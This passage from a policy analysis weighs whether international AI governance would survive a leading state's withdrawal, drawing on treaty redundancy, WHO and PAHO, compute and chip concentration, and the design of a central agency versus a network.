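Investment treaties come closer to true duplicates. They let foreign companies take a government to arbitration, for example over an expropriated mine. Thousands of these treaties exist, mostly between pairs of countries, and each gives much the same protection. A few governments that turned against this kind of arbitration withdrew from some of their treaties. Peinhardt and Wellhausen (2016), in *Withdrawing from Investment Treaties but Protecting Investment*, found that redundancies in the treaty network let these states keep most, if not all, of the international legal protections for foreign investors.

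A company can often get around a cancelled investment treaty by investing through a subsidiary in a third country whose treaty with the host government is still in force. To withdraw the protection completely, the host government would have to end its treaties with every country a company might use. This network of treaties is robust partly because each one is a separate legal commitment with its own exit clause.

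A determined government can still end many treaties at once, as Ecuador did with 16 in May 2017. Protection can also outlast an exit without overlapping treaties. *A Moral Holiday*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, explains that the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016, and an oil company still brought a claim against it the following year. Such a clause does not cover investments made after the exit.

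Treaties are also unusually easy to duplicate, because a legal right to arbitration does not require the laboratories and field staff that make health agencies harder to copy.

### Argentina and the Pan American Health Organization

Argentina left the WHO on 17 March 2026, according to the Argentine outlet Perfil, though the other members declined to recognise the exit. Argentina remained in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which has 35 member states and was founded in 1902, before the WHO. PAHO kept its office in Buenos Aires, and that March Argentina joined an alliance on primary health care that PAHO runs with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

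Membership in the WHO is legally separate from membership in the Pan American Health Organization, so a government that objected to the WHO could leave it and still cooperate on disease within its region. Argentina's neighbours also benefit from this cooperation, since an outbreak in Argentina can reach them quickly.

PAHO is only a partial substitute for the WHO, however. It is also the WHO's regional office for the Americas, so it depends on the WHO for some of its work. It cannot give Argentina a vote on global health rules or coordinate the response to an outbreak that starts in Asia. Gustavo Serlever, who edits The Lancet's Spanish edition, told Perfil that the WHO's role in coordinating emergencies, vaccination and health advice would be hard to replace.

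PAHO could do this for Argentina because Argentina was not essential to it. PAHO would be much less able to make up for an American exit. The United States is responsible for half of PAHO's membership dues, compared with 22 per cent of the WHO's before it left. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports that the United States has fallen nearly $135 million behind on its PAHO dues since 2024. In its budget request for 2027, the Trump administration proposed ending the funding altogether and called PAHO and the WHO "corrupt organizations".

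PAHO has responded by cutting its budget by 17 per cent and expects to shrink from 1,042 posts to about 869. As of September 2026, Congress could still restore the money, and more than 100 former officials from both parties had asked it to. The WHO has filled part of its own gap by raising other members' dues, but PAHO has fewer large economies to ask. The same government's hostility has weakened both the WHO and its most obvious backup.

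### When one decision disables several bodies

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts, as when a flood knocks out two backup generators in the same basement.

Suppose again that the three duplicate bodies each have a 0.2 chance of failing, and that there is a 0.15 chance that a government issues a single order disabling all of them. If it issues no order, each body can still fail independently with probability 0.059, which keeps its total risk at 0.2 (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059). The chance that all three fail is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³, or just over 0.15.

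| | Independent failures | One order causes most failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.008 | 0.150 |
| At least one fails | 0.488 | 0.291 |
| Average number of failures | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Total failure is almost 19 times as likely, even though each body is as reliable as before. Adding more bodies exposed to the same order hardly helps. With ten of them, the probability that all fail is still 0.15, compared with about one in ten million if they were independent.

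Having one body that the order cannot affect helps far more. If one of the three still has a 0.2 probability of failing, but fails independently of the others, the risk that all three fail drops from 0.15 to about 0.03. The interim appeals arrangement at the World Trade Organization has this kind of independence because it needs neither American consent nor American money. Several AI bodies that all relied on access to the same American laboratories would lack it.

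The middle row of the table applies to specialised bodies whose tasks are all essential. For them, a common cause of failure lowers the risk that at least one task goes undone from 0.49 to 0.29, because more of their failures coincide. Whether a shared weakness is harmful therefore depends on whether the bodies are meant to replace one another.

### The American order of January 2026

A single decision can cover many institutions. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered all US departments and agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 of them, 31 inside the UN system and 35 outside it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. The order followed a review that had begun in February 2025.

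The number 66 exaggerates the damage, however, because very few of the bodies were formal treaty organisations. *Opting Out*, Allison Lombardo's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that UN-Water and UN-Oceans are coordinating groups, so leaving them mostly means no longer attending meetings. Most of the 35 bodies outside the UN were voluntary, cheap to belong to and already used to irregular American attendance. Lombardo expects all the bodies to continue, although some may struggle as budgets fall.

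The withdrawals also involved little money. The United States funded 160 international organisations in 2023 and has since left 22 of them, including the WHO and UNESCO, according to the Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support*. Those 22 received about $648 million in 2023, or 4 per cent of American spending on international organisations. The other 20 received less than 1 per cent. The United States also stayed in nearly all of its roughly 200 multilateral treaties, with the climate convention as the possible exception.

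Unpaid contributions did far more harm than the withdrawals. American funding for the ten organisations that received the most in 2023, excluding NATO, fell from about $11.1 billion that year to $4.3 billion in 2025. That $6.8 billion drop is more than ten times what all 22 abandoned organisations had received. The administration asked for core funding for only 25 organisations in 2026, down from 74 in 2024. Budget cuts can weaken more overlapping institutions at once than the withdrawal order, because they also reach organisations that the United States has no plans to leave.

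Congress provides some protection against a US exit. The Center for Global Development reported that Congress was close to approving $1.7 billion for two State Department accounts that fund international organisations, although the administration had asked for only $0.3 billion. A president can end American participation in many bodies without Congress, but has less control over how much money Congress sets aside for them. The administration may still delay or withhold the money Congress approves.

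The order also shows which bodies are likely to fail together. It left out most technical agencies, including those for aviation, shipping, telecommunications and nuclear energy, but covered the UN climate convention, the IPCC and the International Solar Alliance. A government that rejects the purpose of one climate body will probably reject the others for the same reason. This makes redundancy less reliable as protection, because bodies can replace one another only if they do similar work.

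Some overlap remained even in climate policy, because the United States stayed in the UN Environment Programme, where its diplomats can still follow climate discussions. That membership does not replace American money or emission cuts.

Exits can also share a cause without being ordered together. In January the United States left the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe panel that advises on constitutional law. On 28 September it gave notice that it would leave another Council panel, the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), which it had joined in 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left GRECO before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). A network that withstands one round of withdrawals may face another from the same government within months.

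The United States is also a party to the OECD's convention on foreign bribery and the UN Convention against Corruption, which have their own reviews. These reviews are related to GRECO's but mostly cover different subjects. The OECD reviews how countries punish companies that bribe foreign officials, whereas GRECO has examined how countries prevent corruption among their own legislators, judges and prosecutors.

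### What overlap costs

Every separate body needs a head, an office and a budget process. Suppose members have 90 to spend and each secretariat costs 20 to run. A single organisation would have 70 left for its work, while three would have 30 between them. Bodies can save money by sharing offices, staff or a database, but anything they share is another thing that could make them all fail together.

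Governments also have to send similar information to several organisations, perhaps in different formats. Reinsberg notes that powerful states have well-staffed diplomatic missions and can manage many forums at once. A small state may have one official covering several forums, so it has less say in the overlapping system than it would in a single organisation.

The simple arithmetic of redundancy also holds only if each body works as hard as it would alone. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed and built a model in which they choose how hard to work. If one careful inspectorate catches 80 per cent of violations, two that are equally careful and work independently would catch 96 per cent. But if each relaxes because it expects the other to find the problems, and catches only half, together they catch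 75 per cent, fewer than the single careful inspectorate did.

Forum-shopping may be the most serious cost, because a state can choose the body that makes the fewest demands on it. A state that wants to avoid inspection, for example, will prefer a forum that does not inspect. Reinsberg cites research which found that a separate task force against the armed group Boko Haram arose alongside two existing African security organisations because Nigeria resisted outside intervention and wanted to lead the region. A choice of forums need not lead to weaker rules, however. In trade, regional agreements have sometimes let governments with different preferences go further than the whole membership would.

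A second forum also makes it easier to leave the first. Argentina might have hesitated longer over the WHO if its exit had also ended its cooperation through PAHO. Suppose easier exits raise each body's risk of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. Three independent duplicates would then all fail with probability 0.064, still below the 0.2 risk of relying on one body. But the average number of failures would double from 0.6 to 1.2, and the remaining members would spend more time repairing the damage.

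## How concentrated frontier AI is, and what one state's exit would remove

Several institutions offer little protection if they all need access to the same laboratories, data centres or chips. The United States has the most capable models and about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and China is second in both. But neither country can make the most advanced chips on its own. The effect of one state's exit from an AI agreement therefore depends on which state leaves and what the agreement is meant to do.

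### Where the computing capacity is

AI companies train and run their models using compute, the capacity of specialised chips in large data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers by performance, and China about 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific computing, played only marginal roles, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth.

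Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production. By October 2026, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere. The earlier study counted known supercomputers, while this one estimated all chip deliveries, so the difference between their figures for China, 15 and 10 per cent, does not necessarily mean that its share fell.

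China's share is hard to measure. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for known Chinese systems as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022) into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's computing power. These smuggling figures exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

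Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of it is outside the United States, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a data centre falls under the rules of the state where it stands or the state where its owner is based. If the United States left the treaty, an American company's data centre in Norway would stay covered only if the treaty went by location.

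### Who builds the best models

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the leading models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. Their industries are organised differently. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong ones in China. Inspectors could cover much of the American frontier by watching three companies, but in China the next important model might come from a company they had never visited. DeepSeek, for example, was almost unknown before its success in early 2025.

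Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap in capability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

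*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The 4-to-7-month range understates the lag of the other Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in that attack than a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier.

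Other estimates of the lag are longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer version, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag could grow to nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the difference in performance at a record low of about 3 per cent. That could be consistent with a lag of several months, since models can take months to gain the last few points on a test.

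### What a short lag means for the remaining members

The agency's rules would remain useful after an American exit if other members' models were only a short time behind American ones. If China remained a member, some members would have models as good as the current American ones within about half a year, and tests or safety standards written for the American models would then apply to theirs. But the members would have little time to prepare. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

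Publishing a model's weights also makes a departed state's decisions harder to contain, because nobody can recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards. If a state left and its companies then published a dangerous model, people in every member state could download it, regardless of the agency's rules.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American advances. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data after the price has fallen. If the United States left the agency and also closed off its companies' models, it might therefore pull further ahead.

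### The countries that make the chips

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but other countries carry out several essential steps in making them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japan provides silicon wafers and other materials. Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC now has a factory in Arizona, but TechSpot describes an AI chip that still had to go back to Taiwan for final assembly.

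China depends on the same suppliers but has less secure access to them. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and if it had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But China has leverage in cheaper, older types of chip. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that Chinese overproduction could drive other makers out of business and leave the world dependent on China for parts that most electronic devices need.

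Which states an agreement cannot do without therefore depends on whether we consider compute, models or chip supply. Compute adds up across countries, so if a state with 10 per cent leaves, 90 per cent remains. By this measure, only the United States is indispensable. For models, the size of the lead matters more than the share, which makes China important despite its few chips. Chipmaking requires every step, so a factory without the right printing machines cannot produce the chip, however much memory is available. By this measure, the Netherlands matters as much as the United States, despite having very little compute.

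Supply-chain disruptions would affect future computing capacity more than existing capacity. If the Netherlands stopped selling its chipmaking machines, existing data centres and factories could keep running, but new factories would be hard to equip. A halt in Taiwan's production would have effects much sooner. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies found generally no good short-term response to the disruption from a Chinese attempt to take over Taiwan.

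Taiwan also poses a legal problem for an AI agency. It is not a member of the UN, and China would almost certainly object to its joining an intergovernmental body as a state, so the agency might have to deal with the world's most important chipmaker through an informal arrangement from the start.

### How much compute an agreement would still cover

If every state had joined an agreement on data centres, and Epoch AI's estimates of compute shares are right, exits would change the agreement's coverage of the world's compute as follows. The last column assumes that China has twice as much compute as estimated.

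| States that leave | Coverage on current estimates | Coverage if China has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| United States | 28 per cent | 35 per cent |
| China | 90 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Both | 18 per cent | 16 per cent |

An American exit would remove roughly two thirds or more of what the agreement covered, while a Chinese exit would remove less than a fifth. Even a large error in the figure for China would not change this result much. If coverage depended on who owned the data centres instead, an American exit would leave at most 29 per cent covered, because the five largest American owners alone hold 71 per cent. All the other chip-supplying states fall within the remaining 18 per cent, so losing one of them would barely change coverage.

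These figures would overstate coverage after a withdrawal if the agreement applied only to the largest training runs. Nearly all of those take place in the United States and China, so if both withdrew, coverage would be close to zero instead of 18 per cent.

An agreement that the United States never joined would also start at 28 per cent. At the moment this is more likely than a later exit. In November 2026 President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

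### What each task would lose

An AI agency might have several tasks, and one state's exit would damage some more than others. The table gives rough judgements for an agency with all the major states as members.

| Task | United States leaves | China leaves | A chip-supplying state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts and unpublished company data | Experts and some data | Little |
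| Technical standards | Much of their commercial weight | Part of the market | Little |
| Incident reporting | Reports on most of the best models | Reports on their closest rivals | Little |
| Testing of models | Early access to closed models | Little, while developers publish weights | Almost nothing |
| Inspection of data centres | 72 per cent of compute | About 10 per cent | Records of chip sales |
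| Limits on training | Almost everything, in time | Possibly everything, if the United States then refuses limits | Help with enforcement |

Scientific assessment would suffer least, because researchers could still read published work and study open-weight models. But ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their most capable models for months. Without American cooperation, a scientific panel might describe the risks of systems that the companies had already surpassed.

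Standards would keep some force if the remaining members required them of any company selling in their markets. American companies would be well placed to promote their own practices instead, since China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If China left, its companies could still spread their practices through free models, which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes as popular even in the United States.

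Incident reporting already has a partial backup. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes matching statements from both governments. The channel does not depend on any international agency, so it could continue after a state left one. But it connects only two governments, and neither has promised to pass on what it learns. A hospital in Kenya that used an American model might never hear about a fault that the United States had reported to China.

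Whether an agency can test a model depends more on how the company releases it than on whether the company's country is a member. AISI could test the Chinese models without China's permission because their weights were public. Users can reach closed models only through services that the developers control. After an American exit, an agency could still buy ordinary access to American models, but only after their release and with their safeguards on. China's exit would do as much damage if its companies stopped publishing weights, as its government might well want if it worried about misuse or lost profits.

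Outsiders can also learn something about a data centre without entering it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Observing data centres this way resembles monitoring nuclear tests from a distance, but reveals much less. A satellite can show that a site is large and drawing power, but not whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out would require inspectors or the company's records.

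If a supplier such as the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea left, it would mainly weaken enforcement. If members withheld chips to punish a state that broke the limits, a supplier outside the agreement could still sell to that state. The agency would also lose sales records that help it find undeclared data centres.

### Whether one exit would start a race

Of these tasks, limiting training is the most like arms control between rivals. If the United States left and its companies trained without limits, China would have a strong reason to follow, but perhaps not at once. Suppose the agency had banned models more capable than the best American ones at the time of the exit. A Chinese company seven months behind would need about seven months to reach that limit, so until then the ban would barely restrict China. The remaining members could use that time to bargain with the United States. After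 that, the ban would hold Chinese companies back while American ones pulled further ahead, and China would probably leave too.

A tighter limit would remove this delay. For example, a cap on how much compute each country could add would from the first day hold back China, which has more catching up to do.

If China left first, many American politicians would want to lift the limits immediately. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". But ChinaTalk argues that the United States could afford to slow down on its own. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of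 about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover about half of it through distillation. Chinese companies would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

If American companies progressed at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month. If Chinese progress depended entirely on American advances, it would slow down too, and the lead would stay at seven months. ChinaTalk predicts that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

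There is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, and the amount may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If these safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China. Even on ChinaTalk's estimate, the United States could not keep to a training limit alone indefinitely. The lead gives the two countries some leeway that evenly matched nuclear rivals lack, so a limit would probably be reciprocal in the long run but could last for months without one side.

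A state considering withdrawal also has to weigh what it still needs from the others. The United States, for example, wants China to show restraint. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the United States left, it would find it much harder to demand limits on such models, and Chinese companies might within months match whatever American ones built. But Bessent concluded that the best defence was to keep the American lead, and a government that believes this will not value Chinese restraint very highly.

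The United States also needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. These suppliers could refuse to sell to a state that had left, but they are unlikely to refuse the United States, whose companies are among their most important customers and whose military protects several of them.

The threat of losing chips would be more believable against China, but the United States has already carried out much of it, so China has less to lose by leaving. The United States bars sales of its best chips to China, and on 16 November it tightened its restrictions again, including on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Access to chips might work better as a reward for staying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself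 until at least 2028 or 2029. But Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it may already buy because it wants to develop its own chips, so the offer might not be worth much to Beijing.

When Trump and President Xi met in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. The understanding appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, VOA reports, and nobody has described a way to check it. Both governments have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, so either might keep humans involved even if the other stopped. But Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If one side gained an advantage by deciding faster, the other would find it harder to keep waiting for a human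 to decide.

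## The argument that a central AI agency is more exposed to exit than a network

If either the United States or China could end a limit on AI training by leaving, it may seem unwise to build one agency around both of them. The argument for dividing the work among several linked bodies instead has four premises:

1. A leading AI state will probably leave the agency, or stop cooperating with it, at some point.
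2. Its exit would end the agency's main function.
3. A network doing the same work would lose less.
4. This advantage outweighs what a central body adds.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

### What centralisation offers and what it risks

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a central agency with a network. They found that political power and efficiency favour a central body. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no such centre, and for decades the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged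 the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. A single AI agency would also spare small states and charities the cost of attending many meetings, and avoid the need for several bodies to hire the same scarce experts.

But they also warned that a central agency could be a "slow and brittle institution". In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. AI talks could be slow too, because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. Once established, a central agency might adapt badly to change, and it would give lobbyists a single target. A public failure could also discredit better proposals.

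Cihon and colleagues argued that a network would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once. This is true only if the parts can replace one another. They also thought that brittleness depends much more on an institution's design than on centralisation. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. A peer-reviewed version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, reached the same conclusion after applying the comparison to AI that could match human workers at every task.

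### How the United States and China have treated AI bodies

American policy is the best evidence for the premise that a leading state will leave or stop cooperating. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7. The United States joined a looser successor, the Global Partnership on AI, when it began in 2020. The United States and China both signed the declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States refused, but both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

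The United States also helped found an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, which did not include China. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models, so this was a change of emphasis rather than an exit. At the UN, the General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue between governments. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

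None of these bodies can inspect a company or limit a training run. A government that votes against a panel of scientists would probably be much harder to keep in an agency with those powers.

China has been more willing to join AI bodies and has begun to build its own. According to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026), it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian ones among the founders. Neither the United States nor any EU member was among them. The UN Secretary-General attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to KBC's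 *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no inspections or limits on training. China's membership is therefore weak evidence that China would stay in an agency whose inspectors entered its data centres. The organisation also gives China another forum if it left such an agency.

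The United States and China have cooperated most directly in talks outside any agency. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the two countries' presidents met in September 2026, the White House said a new dialogue on AI would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

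The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer US-China coordination on AI safety, despite Trump's opposition to global regulation. They are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

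The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thinks the channel could remain useful during tense periods if it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

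Even a modest yearly risk of exit becomes substantial over a decade. If the United States and China each had a 5 per cent chance of leaving an agency in any year, the chance that at least one would leave within ten years would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). At 2 per cent a year, it would be 33 per cent.

However, current American policy is poor evidence of how long the United States would stay in such an agency. The agency would include both states only if an American government chose to join, and that government would have to see AI very differently from the present one. The United States has also remained in the IAEA through many changes of president. But a later president could reverse the decision to join, as happened twice with the Paris Agreement. An exit or a long period of non-cooperation seems likely over several decades, but is much less certain within the first few years, which may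 matter most for AI.

### Whether an exit would end the main function

An exit would harm inspections and training limits far more than scientific assessment or technical standards, so whether the second premise holds depends on the agency's main purpose.

The most demanding recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban clusters of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

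Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, developers in a third country might catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, the exit of either leading state would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the remaining members would have some months to respond.

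An agency that mainly wrote standards or collected accident reports would be more likely to survive an exit. But many advocates of a central agency want one because they think standards and reports are not enough. Making an agency more resilient by removing its power to limit training would leave them without the protection they wanted.

### Whether a network could inspect or limit training

A network may appear to lose less in an exit because it does less. Existing AI bodies share test methods, assess risks and discuss policy. None of them limits training, so an American exit cannot remove such a limit. A fair comparison requires a network that attempts the same tasks as the agency.

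Scher and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a loose, voluntary arrangement could monitor chips. If states chose which chips to submit for monitoring, some would refuse, and the others would suspect one another of hiding chips. Inspectors also need physical access to chips, so they must know where the chips are. The MIRI draft therefore calls for a search for existing chips, using police, intelligence agencies and records of sales and electricity use.

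The limits would also need updating. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The draft tries to slow this trend by banning some research. It also lets a technical body revise the definitions, unless the two leading states block the change. In a network, several bodies might have to revise their rules together, and a company could exploit any gap between them.

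A network could still include a strict limit. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under bilateral treaties, without an international agency. The United States and China could sign a similar treaty on AI training, while national institutes tested models and a separate organisation tracked chip sales.

That limit would still be a reciprocal obligation, so it would probably lapse if either state left, whether it came from a central agency or a bilateral treaty. A network therefore protects the function that matters most to supporters of training limits no better than a central agency does.

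In a network, a state that leaves one body can keep cooperating through the others. It could leave the treaty on training limits and still report accidents and share tests, much as Argentina left the WHO but stayed in the Pan American Health Organization. This advantage would disappear if a government left the whole network by a single order, or if all the bodies needed access to the same laboratories.

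### Whether smaller losses outweigh what a central body adds

A design that loses less after an exit can still be the worse choice. Suppose a central agency provides benefits worth 10 a year while both leading states belong, and 2 after one leaves. A network provides 6 while both belong and 4 after one leaves. The agency loses 8 and the network only 2, but the agency provides more as long as both states stay.

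If a leading state is absent a share *p* of the time, the agency provides an average of 10 − 8*p* and the network 6 − 2*p*. The agency is better unless the state is absent more than two thirds of the time. If the agency provides only 7 with both states present, it is better only if the state is absent less than a third of the time. The argument for a network therefore depends on the damage from an exit, how much better the agency works at full strength, and how long it stays at full strength.

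The timing of the benefits also matters. By Cihon and colleagues' count, the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and about eight more to enter into force. An AI agency that took as long would provide no benefits in the meantime, while small bodies could start sooner. But an agency that restrained a dangerous race for five years might have done most of its good before a member left.

A central agency can also lose some of its power by seeking broad membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement's obligations for every party so that an American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States left anyway. A central AI agency might make similar concessions to a major power and still lose it as a member.

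Several writers expect a network whatever its merits. Klein and Patrick (2024) predicted that AI would have a regime complex instead of a single institution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* argues that in 2025 the debate turned away from the ideal of global coherence. These judgements concern what governments will accept and do not show that a fragmented system can prevent an AI race.

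Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a framework convention, a general treaty that states can build on with more specific agreements. A state might reject an agreement on training limits but stay in the convention and keep taking part in its meetings. However, it could also leave both. The United States has left the Paris Agreement and plans to leave the underlying climate convention too.

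### Why founders include exit clauses

The drafters of an AI agency's treaty could try to make withdrawal harder, for example by leaving out an exit clause, but states that expect to be outvoted may then refuse to join. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examines the founding treaties of 264 organisations created after 1943.

| Voting rule | Organisations | Number with an exit clause | Share |
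|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41 per cent |
| Majority | 122 | 70 | 57 per cent |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77 per cent |

States need an exit clause less if they can veto decisions. Without a veto, the right to leave gives them some protection, because the majority knows they may leave if it pushes them too far. Exit clauses and voting rules tend to be correlated in the data, though Daßler and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

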